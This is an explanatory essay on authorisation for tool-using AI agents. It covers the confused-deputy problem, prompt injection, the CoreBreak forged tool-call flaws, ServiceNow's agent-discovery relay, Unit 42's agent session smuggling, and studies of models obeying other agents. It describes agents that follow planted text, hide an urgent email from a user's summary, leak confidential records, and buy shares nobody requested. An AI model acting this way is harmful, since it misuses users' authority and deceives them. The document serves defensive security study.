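# Implicit delegation between AI agents as an attack surface, and the lack of a standard delegation format

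## Agents, tool calls and access control

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's requests. A model alone produces text, but the software lets it search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. The agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last. Agents also hand work to one another. An orchestrator splits a job into parts and passes them to sub-agents, or contacts an agent that another company runs.

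The person who asks an agent for a report has one set of permissions, the agent usually runs with another, and the systems it contacts apply their own rules. Delegation means one party letting another act on its behalf. It is explicit when it leaves a record that a machine can check. Agents often act without such a record, following instructions in ordinary language with whatever permissions they have. Attackers can exploit this implicit delegation. Engineers disagree about whether preventing this requires a common delegation format, a data structure from which any system could read who had let whom do what.

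Take Ana, who works in sales. Her company lets her see sales totals for each region but not customers' names. She asks an AI assistant for a chart of the quarter's sales. Suppose first that the assistant can look up the totals itself.

### One tool call from start to finish

Before Ana types anything, the assistant's developers have described each tool it can use: its name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it takes. A tool for sales totals might take a region and a quarter. The host program, the software that runs the assistant, sends these descriptions to the model as text along with Ana's request. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message (the instructions that accompany the conversation) and use up part of the model's limited context.

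The model then emits a structured request with the name of the sales tool and the values "north" and "third quarter" filled in. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host program reads the request, finds the code behind the tool's name and runs it. If the sales database requires a credential, the program supplies a key or token from its own store, where somebody at the company put it earlier. The model receives only the schema and the result, so it never needs to see the credential.

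The database returns the figures, the program adds them to the conversation, and the model either writes its answer to Ana or outputs another tool call. The cycle repeats until the model outputs no more tool calls. OpenAI's guide describes the same cycle in five steps. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer usually sees only the finished results.

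Ana wanted the totals, the model picked the tool and its arguments, the host program held the credential, and the database received the request. In a conventional application, the permission check applies to a logged-in user and a particular object or transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that agents strain this arrangement because the parties that request the action, choose it and hold the credential can all be different. The database receives a valid key and a well-formed query, but neither shows whether Ana wanted that query, whether the model misread her, or whether a sentence in a document the model had read triggered the call.

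Developers can limit what the model chooses. In its guide, OpenAI advises against asking the model for an argument that the program already has. For example, a refund tool can take the order number from the program's own data instead of from the model. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because text that misleads the model cannot change a value that the model does not supply. If the program took Ana's region from her login, the wording of her request could not change it to someone else's.

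The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A developer puts an MCP server in front of a database or other service, and any application with an MCP client can request the server's list of tools and call one by name. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these calls, requires servers to implement access controls. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

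Many developers publish MCP servers openly, so researchers can count them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025 there had been about 4,900 tools. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Human validators agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. The last group made up 36% of the published tools, or roughly 64,000, but about 65% of downloads, up from 27% at the start of the period.

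The download shares are rough because they count installations rather than calls, cover only 3,854 of the servers, and count each installation of a server towards every tool on it. The total is more reliable, but it excludes tools that companies build for themselves and stops in February 2026. Use has hardly slowed since then. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits.

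Stein also found that general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein observes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use and an obvious risk, whereas a browser tool can fetch a necessary file or malware. A reviewer who sees that an agent has permission to "use the browser" therefore learns very little about what the agent will do with it.

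### The vocabulary of access control

Access control means deciding which requests a computer system should carry out. It is much older than AI agents, but most of its terms fit them well enough. A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority one can state, limit and record. Ana, her employer, the assistant and the database are all principals. Authority is the set of actions a principal can cause, directly or through others.

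Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that principal may have what it asks for. People often confuse the two, which is harmful with agents because proof that a request came from the assistant does not show that the assistant may make it for Ana.

Principals authenticate with credentials, many of which are bearer tokens that work for whoever presents them. A static API key, a long-lived secret that one program uses to identify itself to another, works the same way. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it does not show that the model chose the call for a purpose anyone had approved.

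The scope of a token or grant is the set of permissions it carries, such as reading files or sending email. Scopes are usually coarse. Surapani and colleagues describe an ordinary permission to send email that does not specify who may receive the message, what it may contain or which task it belongs to.

OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on their account with another service without giving it their password. The user approves a set of scopes, an authorisation server issues the application a token carrying those scopes, and the service holding the data checks the token when the application makes a request. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes such a grant as answering the question "may this client act for this user against this resource?" The authorisation server answers it when issuing the token, before the agent has read anything or decided what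 to do.

An enforcement point is software outside the model that checks each call an agent makes and allows or refuses it according to policy. It can sit in the host program, at the service, or in a gateway between them. Developers sometimes put the rule in the model's instructions instead ("always ask before deleting"). Muruaga argues that this is not equivalent, because a model can ignore an instruction and hostile text can override it. Surapani and colleagues likewise hold that an authorisation system may consider a model's output but must never treat it as the decision.

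The quality of the check depends on the information it receives. An MCP server can tailor its tool list to the scopes a caller presents, so that the list the model receives omits tools the caller may not use. Since July 2026, MCP requests over the web have also carried the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. Developers can have selected arguments copied into headers too. In the specification's example, a database tool takes a region and a query; the region is copied into a header, while the query stays in the body. A gateway that reads only headers could restrict this tool to one region, but could not restrict the queries made within that region.

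### One agent calling another

Now take away the assistant's access to sales data. The company has a separate finance agent for that, and the assistant must ask it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for requests that pass work between agents built by different teams or companies. Systems often use it alongside MCP, which covers an agent's use of tools. Google published A2A in April 2025. Its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

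*A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide by Ghumare (2026), describes the exchange. The assistant first fetches the finance agent's Agent Card, a small file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. It then sends a message. The finance agent may reply at once or open a task, with an identifier and a state that the assistant can track until the work ends. The task can pause while the finance agent waits for more information or authorisation. The finished task produces an artifact, the protocol's word for a task's output, which for Ana is a chart.

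To the assistant, this looks like a slow tool call, but it is a different kind of request. The sales tool took a region and a quarter, and fixed code turned them into a query. In the example message Ghumare gives, a client asks for a driving route that avoids tolls in one short line of English, with a bearer token attached. A2A messages can also carry structured data, but in either case the receiving agent's model determines what the request requires and which tools to use.

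When the assistant queried the database itself, its host program supplied the key. Here, the assistant's token lets it send requests to the finance agent, which opens the database with its own credential.

The calling agent also cannot see how the other agent carries out the task. A2A is designed for opaque agents. The caller receives a card, a task identifier and a succession of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, treat this as a merit, since the caller needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. In their example, a restaurant manager's agent orders an urgent ingredient from suppliers' agents. Opacity is reasonable there, because a restaurant has no good reason to inspect its supplier's software. It suits access control less well, because the actions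 that most need a check take place out of the caller's sight, under a credential that the caller does not hold.

A signed Agent Card helps only a little. The signature lets the assistant detect tampering with the card but, as Ghumare notes, does not establish whether the assistant should give work to the organisation behind the key.

Tools and agents can be hard to tell apart from outside. Jones and Blount distinguish them by the type of interaction, not by the code behind the address, and acknowledge that a developer might offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool. An assistant that calls what looks like a plain function may therefore be calling another model that interprets the request itself and has its own credentials.

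### Ana's chart

Ana's full request involves both kinds of call. She asks the assistant for a sales chart, and the assistant asks the finance agent, which can read every sales record. The finance agent does not draw charts, so it calls an outside company's charting service. The assistant then returns the finished chart to Ana.

| Party | Permissions it holds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | See sales totals by region; use the assistant | May not see customer names |
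| Assistant | Send requests to the finance agent | Cannot read sales records itself |
| Finance agent | Read every sales record, names included; call the charting service | None that depend on who is asking |
| Charting service | Draw a chart from the data it receives | Has no right to customer names; the company does not control what it keeps |

Data can leak along this route even when every check succeeds and nobody has stolen a password. Ana has logged in, the assistant's token is valid, and the finance agent is entitled both to read the records and to call the service. If the finance agent sends the service whole records when totals would have been enough, customer names leave the company. If the chart labels its bars with the largest accounts, Ana sees information her employer meant to keep from her. Security engineers call a program in the finance agent's position a "confused deputy"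 because it uses its legitimate authority for a party that lacks it.

Ana's permission covers her use of the assistant. There is little doubt that the assistant may send a request to the finance agent, but the request is Ana's, so the limits on her access should be passed along with it.

It is harder to decide whose permission should apply to the database read. A regional total is a sum over individual sales, which Ana is not allowed to see, so an agent limited to her permissions could not calculate it unless the database offers ready-made totals. The finance agent's permission therefore has to cover the read, and Ana's has to cover whatever is returned to her.

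Neither of those permissions is enough for the call to the charting service, because permission to read a record does not imply permission to send it to another firm. The company decides what can be sent, and it might reasonably allow totals but not names.

Surapani and colleagues describe the general test in similar terms, as whether the correct principal authorised this specific action within the intended scope. An agent's possession of a credential does not establish that. To apply the test to Ana's chart, the finance agent, or an enforcement point beside it, would have to know that the request began with Ana and what she may see. The assistant's message may include neither fact, since "Make a chart of third-quarter sales by region" is a usable request without them.

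## Why a tool call can misuse authority

Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* named this problem. It recounts a "nearly true" accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run.

### The compiler and the billing file

Anyone who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX.

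The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The permission check worked as intended and correctly established that the compiler could write in SYSX. But the company needed to know whether the user could write there, and the compiler's request to open the file did not include that information.

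Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a right to write there. It could refuse to write only to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

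The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Adding a tool or a credential to a working agent can cause the same problem.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own license, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Security engineers call this ambient authority, where permissions apply to whatever a program does without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom.

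Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and the user's before opening a file. Under the user's authority, a request to open the billing file would fail. This solved the billing file problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system controlled other things besides files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

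Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it, and a program cannot forge one. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. Neither the user nor the compiler would have a capability for the billing file, so neither could direct output to it, even if they knew its name. The operating system would no longer have to work out whose permission to check, because the permission comes with the reference.

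This fully solves Hardy's case, where nobody deceived the compiler and it put the output exactly where the user told it to. But suppose the compiler were a language model, and a comment in the source code persuaded it that debugging output belongs in the statistics file. It would use its valid capability for that file and overwrite the statistics. Joining the name to the right doesn't prevent this, because the compiler legitimately has both. The billing file would survive, because the compiler never held a capability for it and no comment can create one.

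If a program can be manipulated, capabilities therefore limit the damage to what the program has the authority to do. This limit is very useful if the program can access only one statistics file, but much less so if it can access a whole mailbox and send messages to anyone.

### Prompt injection as a failure of authorisation

At Tymshare the user both made the request and chose the file. In an agent's tool call, as with Ana's sales totals, a person makes the request, a model chooses the call, a separate program holds the credential, and a separate service receives the call. The model's choice depends on everything it has read, including web pages, emails and the results of earlier calls. People with no account on the system can write some of that material.

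A tool call can also lose the identity of the person who asked for it. In Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted service for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), this depends on how callers log in to the harness, the program that runs the agent. According to *Security and access controls* in AWS's documentation, if callers use a token from an identity provider, the harness can pass on the user's identity so that tools act with that user's permissions. If they use AWS's own signed requests, the harness does not pass it on.

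Prompt injection exploits this separation. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to attack agents this way. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the inbox contains a fake marketing message with text aimed at the model. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user an ordinary-looking answer.

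The attacker only needed to be able to send an email. The agent then did the damage using the user's authority over their own inbox. The mail service receives a valid credential and a request that the user might well have made, so checking the credential would not detect the attack. A list of permitted tools would not have helped either, because the designers of the competition chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, and an assistant that sorts email needs to be able to mark messages as read.

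Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. They propose tracking both who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. An inbox requires both because the user can authorise an agent to read it, but strangers can write to it. A sound decision about a tool call would depend on whether the user's authority covers the action and whether the content that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it. Checking the credential can establish at most the first.

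When an agent misuses a user's credential because of something it has read, both the model and the way the call was authorised can be at fault. A competent human assistant would not take orders from an advertisement, and better training makes models less likely to do so, but that training is up to the model's developer. The people who deploy the agent can act now by no longer letting the model's choice determine what the user's credential is used for. This is difficult because, after a model has read twenty emails, it is often impossible to tell which of them led to a particular call. A cautious rule that treats the call as suspect because any one of them could have caused it will block a good deal of legitimate work.

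Some cases are easier because the developer has let the model set a value that a security rule depends on. AWS disclosed two of these in the summer of 2026, both in ready-made tools for Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns tools that store an agent's memories. They separated different customers' data by a single name field, which the model could fill in. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a tool for web requests. Operators could restrict a credential to approved hosts, but the model could choose a proxy, an intermediate machine that relays the request. These flaws closely resemble the one involving Tymshare's file name, except that the value might now come from a stranger's web page. The remedy is for the program to supply such values itself, which OpenAI's developer guide recommends for other reasons.

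### CoreBreak

In all these cases, the model produced the tool call. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws that did not require the model to do so. They named the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that products from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data formatted as a tool call, or as a person's approval of one, without checking where it came from. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its training and instructions could not prevent them.

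The attacks had quite different preconditions. The severity scores below use CVSS, an industry scale that runs from 0 to 10.

| Product | What an attacker needed | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: Bedrock AgentCore harness | A login with the right to send the agent requests | 8.6 | The service rejects tool calls that a caller places in the final message |
| Google: Agent Development Kit for Python, tool confirmations | A way to add or alter events in the session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0 compares each confirmation with the original call |
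| Google: the same kit, resumable mode | A way to submit a user message containing a tool call | No separate score | Version 2.5.0 rejects tool calls in user messages |
| Vercel: packages that run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Hostile code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | 6.3 for each package | The relay accepts a call only if it matches one the model has just made |

The AWS flaw is the simplest. A caller could end a request with a ready-made tool call, and the harness would run it as if it had come from the model. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), this reached only the tools configured on that harness, so an attacker gained nothing from a harness without tools. AWS fixed the service for all customers by July 31.

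Google's kit lets developers mark a tool as sensitive, so that a call waits until a person confirms it. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that the kit failed to check whether the tool belonged to the running agent, whether it required confirmation, and whether the confirmation matched the original call. An attacker could therefore forge the approval of a person who had never seen the request. Google rated the flaw's general severity at 9.3, but a given company's exposure depended on who could write to its session histories and what its tools could do.

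Vercel had a local flaw in software that relayed tool calls from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted code, to the host machine. The relay accepted tool calls from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, a test that hostile code could pass. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, such code could then look up secrets and call cloud services, among other things. The corrected relay requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact tool and input that it has observed the model request. In June, Vercel had already fixed a related weakness that let a client forge approvals, crediting Anthropic's security team and its model Claude.

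One path remained open in the Strands code, on which the researchers believe AWS built the AgentCore harness. The Hacker News confirmed that on August 5 the Python version of Strands still skipped the model whenever the latest message contained a tool call. A contributor had proposed removing this behavior in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, part of the kit's documentation, now warns that whoever writes such a message "chooses the tool and its arguments outright", and tells developers to build the message history from their own application's data. AWS's documentation notes that customers who run their own agents on AgentCore Runtime, without the harness, get "no server-side protection" against these messages.

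AWS regards this as the customer's responsibility and compares it to any service that accepts data from authorised callers. That is reasonable for an application that writes its own message history. But the general shortcut is harder to defend because Strands already has a separate, narrower route for resuming a call that the agent itself stored before an interruption. A warning also protects only the developers who read it. It is unclear whether anyone exploited any of the flaws before the vendors fixed them, because the vendors' advisories do not cover this. Ingber and Ivgi sent their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it.

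CoreBreak and prompt injection need different fixes. Vercel's new relay would pass a call from a model under an attacker's influence, because the model actually made the call. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have protected AWS's customers, since an attacker could bypass the model.

### The argument for assuming a hijacked model

If a model's output must never count as an authorisation decision, then a system's security should hold even when an attacker fully controls that output. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

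1. Agents read text that outsiders can write.
2. No known method of training guarantees that a model will never obey such text.
3. A model that obeys it can cause any action that the host program would carry out at its request.
4. Attackers can try many times, and defenders cannot tell beforehand which attempt will work.
5. So if some harm must never happen, its prevention cannot depend on what the model chooses.

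Agents read text written by outsiders because much of their work involves email, websites and other people's code. Even an agent confined to a company's internal records may read such text, since customers and suppliers often write parts of those records.

The claim about training rests on experience. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model sometimes failed. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, and they take this as a sign of a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. They also cite earlier defences that blocked every attack in testing but failed once attackers adapted to them. None of this proves that a reliable method is impossible, and someone who expects one soon can reject this step, but no such method exists yet.

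Engineers have the most control at the step between a hijacked model and harmful actions. As with the deceived compiler, the damage cannot exceed the authority available. If the host program will not send customer names to another company, the model cannot get them sent, however thoroughly someone has fooled it.

I would not want the conclusion to sound broader than it is.

The argument applies only to harms that a rule about actions could prevent, such as a payment above a set limit. In the email scenario, an enforcement point might have stopped the assistant from marking the deadline message as read. But the assistant needed no tool call to leave the message out of the summary, and no permission check can ensure that a summary is complete. The main defence against that kind of harm is still the model's own resistance.

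### Whether more robust models would be enough

One objection is that models are improving so quickly that the worst case will soon stop mattering, and recent figures give it some support. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that in August 2026 attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. Attacks on the newer model therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one eighteenth of the earlier rate.

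OpenAI produced these figures with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so they may overstate the model's resistance to attackers that work differently. Results also depend heavily on the test. In the public competition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a rate of 4.7% for the same Claude model on a benchmark of very strong attacks.

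The setting matters as much, so a good score in coding is weak evidence of how well an agent resists attacks when it uses a browser. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

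A low success rate can mislead mainly because attackers can repeat their attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 4.5, where *p* is 4.7%, that chance would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Real attempts are evidently not independent, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds early. Repetition therefore helps attackers a great deal, though less than the formula implies.

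At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the formula gives a 19% chance of at least one success after a hundred attempts and 88% after a thousand, though the true figures are probably lower. An attacker can also spread the attempts across many agents. If a million agents each read one hostile message and the same rate applied, about 2,100 attacks would succeed.

These percentages don't measure the probability of a break-in at a real company. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, and real attackers seldom have that information. A failure rate of 0.2% under deliberate attack may well be acceptable for a task whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. It is hard to justify relying on that rate alone for payments, or for records that can't be recalled once they leave the company.

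Robustness to hostile instructions also doesn't solve Hardy's original problem. The compiler at Tymshare had no hostile instruction to resist; it used the file name the user supplied. Likewise, customer names could leak through Ana's chart even if no agent involved ever obeyed a hostile instruction.

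## What changes when one agent calls another

In code, a call from Ana's assistant to the finance agent can look much like a call to the sales database, but the two differ in ways an attacker can exploit.

| | Call to a conventional service | Call to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Named fields with permitted values | Usually free text |
| Action | The same code each time | Whatever steps the agent's model chooses |
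| Memory | Usually none between calls | Often the whole conversation so far |
| Credentials | Those that one function needs | Everything the agent holds for any of its tasks, or the rights of whoever started the task |
| Reply | Data in an expected format | Text that the calling model may treat as an instruction |

A caller can't use a sales tool to request customers' names if the tool accepts only a region and a quarter. A finance agent accepts free text, so anyone who can influence the wording of an assistant's message to it can request any action the agent is able to perform.

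A reviewer can read the sales tool's code and work out the worst it could do. This is harder with the finance agent, because its model picks its steps after the request arrives, and one of them may be a call to yet another agent. An attacker without access to the charting service can still reach it by giving the finance agent a plausible reason to use it.

If an agent remembers earlier messages, an attacker can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. The agent's memory can also outlast the conversation. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how text from a web page or a tool's result can end up in the files an agent keeps as memory or configuration. The host program later loads those files into the model's input under a more trusted label than the text first had, which gives the text more influence over the model.

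Because agents hold different credentials, an attacker with little authority has a reason to look for an agent with more. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the deputy is now an agent with general permissions that takes requests in plain English.

Finally, an agent that receives a request can reply with instructions for the agent that sent it. A mail service can return hostile text too, so this is only a difference of degree. But the way text reaches a model can change how the model handles it. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of whether models would rely on false data that an attacker had planted. GPT-5.1 never relied on the data when it appeared as plain text in the prompt, but always did when the same data came through a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o behaved almost identically either way. A company that tests a model by pasting hostile text into a chat window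 could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

### Forged, compromised and relaying senders

Suppose the finance agent receives a message that appears to come from the assistant and asks for customers' names. Someone else may have sent it while posing as the assistant. An attacker may have compromised the assistant and used it to send the message. Or the assistant may be working as intended but have passed on hostile text it read.

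Authentication lets the finance agent detect a forged message, because an impostor lacks the assistant's key. It doesn't help if the assistant is compromised or is relaying someone else's instructions, because the assistant still uses the right key. Stronger cryptography wouldn't fix this, since it would only confirm more reliably that the message came from the assistant, which is true.

The boundary between a compromised agent and a relaying one isn't sharp, since an agent that obeys hostile text is briefly under the attacker's control. The distinction still matters for repair because the owner has to remove or rebuild a compromised agent, whereas a relaying agent will work normally on its next input and may show no sign that anything happened.

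A relay of this kind affected the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit in August 2026. It was separate from the CoreBreak flaws in the kit itself. According to Pillar Security, which found the relay, the repository ran low-privileged agents that responded whenever a member of the public opened an issue or proposed a change, and high-privileged agents meant only for maintainers. Aviatrix, another security company, explains that a public issue could lead the agent that sorted issues to trigger the one that fixed code. The authorisation check let the request through because it did come from the project's trusted bot account. The OECD's incident record, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), lists access to credentials and tampering with proposed code changes among the possible results. Google removed three workflows after the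 researchers demonstrated the attack.

One experiment seems to contradict the claim that authentication stops only forgery. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each, on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. Every attack was run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the paper reports the highest of the three success rates. Attacks carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. When every message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, the rate fell to 2.8%.

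Paul and Nandy's explanation is that injected text cannot forge a signature. That would account for messages that an attacker inserts between two agents. But in one attack in this group, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it would presumably sign.

Signing alone also doesn't explain the group's result. The group contains four attacks, and Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of them. The fourth, which floods an agent with so much text that it loses sight of its original instructions, had succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the group's rate would still have been 7%. Something else must have helped, perhaps the origin record, which lists the task that produced a message and the agents that contributed to it. That record contains much more than the caller's identity and is the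 more promising part of the defence.

### ServiceNow: one flaw patched, one behaviour left as designed

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, found a forged-sender flaw and a relay among ServiceNow's AI agents.

The forgery exploited a channel that let outside agents and chat programs send requests. An outside program identified itself with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. To act for a user, the program then needed only that user's email address, with no password or second factor. AppOmni showed that an outsider without an account could impersonate an administrator and have an agent create a new account with full privileges. ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3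 out of 10, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of earlier exploitation.

The relay used a feature called agent discovery, which lets ServiceNow's agents recruit one another for work they can't do alone. Discovery works only if the underlying model supports it, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is set to be discoverable. All three conditions held by default.

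Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and put hostile text in the description of that user's ticket. An administrator then set a harmless agent to work on the ticket. The agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account the administrator role or emailed records out of the company.

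By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who had started the interaction. Security engineers often recommend this, and it would help in Ana's case, where the finance agent has broader permissions than she does. Here it helped the attacker, because the software checked the administrator's permissions, which allowed access to the confidential ticket. Passing a user's identity along the chain stops that user from exceeding their own permissions, but it doesn't protect them from hostile text written by someone with fewer permissions.

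ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. This position has some merit, because customers want agents that cooperate and the attack works only when powerful tools run without a person's approval. Administrators can require that approval, and they can also divide agents into smaller teams. But the product grouped agents automatically, and AppOmni notes that users often didn't realise this. It is a lot to expect administrators to correct a setting they don't know exists. AppOmni benefits from the alarm because it sells software that monitors these agents, but ServiceNow does not dispute what the agents did.

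### Agent session smuggling

An attacker can also run the agent being called. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations in which a malicious agent attacks the agent that gave it work, a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling.

In both demonstrations, a user talks to a financial assistant that can see their portfolio and buy shares. The user asks for news about the AI market, and the assistant passes the request over A2A to a research assistant that the attacker controls. In the first demonstration, the research assistant replies with a series of questions that look like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answers them and gradually discloses its conversation with the user, its instructions and the details of its tools. The research assistant delivers the news only after getting these answers. In the second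 demonstration, the research assistant inserts extra demands before the news summary, and the financial assistant buys ten shares that the user never asked for.

An ordinary chat window would show the user only the news summary. Unit 42 saw the rest because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step.

Unit 42 states that its research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". It blames the trust that agents place in one another, and expects the same problem with any protocol that maintains a conversation over several turns. That seems right, because A2A delivered every message to the correct party, and an agent may have good reason to ask a question mid-task. The purchase went through because the financial assistant had permission to trade and nothing outside its model compared the trade with what the user had requested. Whoever builds the calling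 agent is therefore mainly responsible for the fix.

According to Unit 42, MCP servers are less suited to this attack because they generally handle each call separately and don't use a model to adapt their replies. Unit 42 also considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents involved.

Unit 42 acknowledges that signed Agent Cards don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. It mainly recommends having a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. Such approval would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have done less to prevent the leak, because the assistant disclosed the information simply by answering questions. Unit 42 gives no success rate for either demonstration and has not seen the attack in real use.

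### Whether models obey other agents more readily

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request from a user will carry it out for another agent. They gave 18 models command-line access and tried to get each to run malware on a test machine. The request came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had read such a document and passed on the command.

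All 18 models ran the malware for another agent at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the document, and Llama 4 had resisted both the document and the user. The headline figures make the models look uniformly weak because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 runs (six wordings, with at most three runs each). Their detailed results show more of the difference between senders.

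| | Request from a user | Hidden in a document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that complied at least once | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Share of all model and wording pairs that led to compliance | About 74% | About 58% | About 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 wordings | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Averaged over all the models, another agent was only slightly more persuasive than a user. For the most cautious models the gap was large.

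Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to the trust between agents, which they describe as the only factor that varied. But the receiving agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call on it, and it received the command alone. When the command came from users or documents, it was surrounded by strange spellings or orders to ignore prior knowledge, which are signs of an attack. The receiving model may have complied because the first agent had removed those signs, not because it trusts other agents. The damage is the same either way, but training a model to be wary of other agents would not restore those signs.

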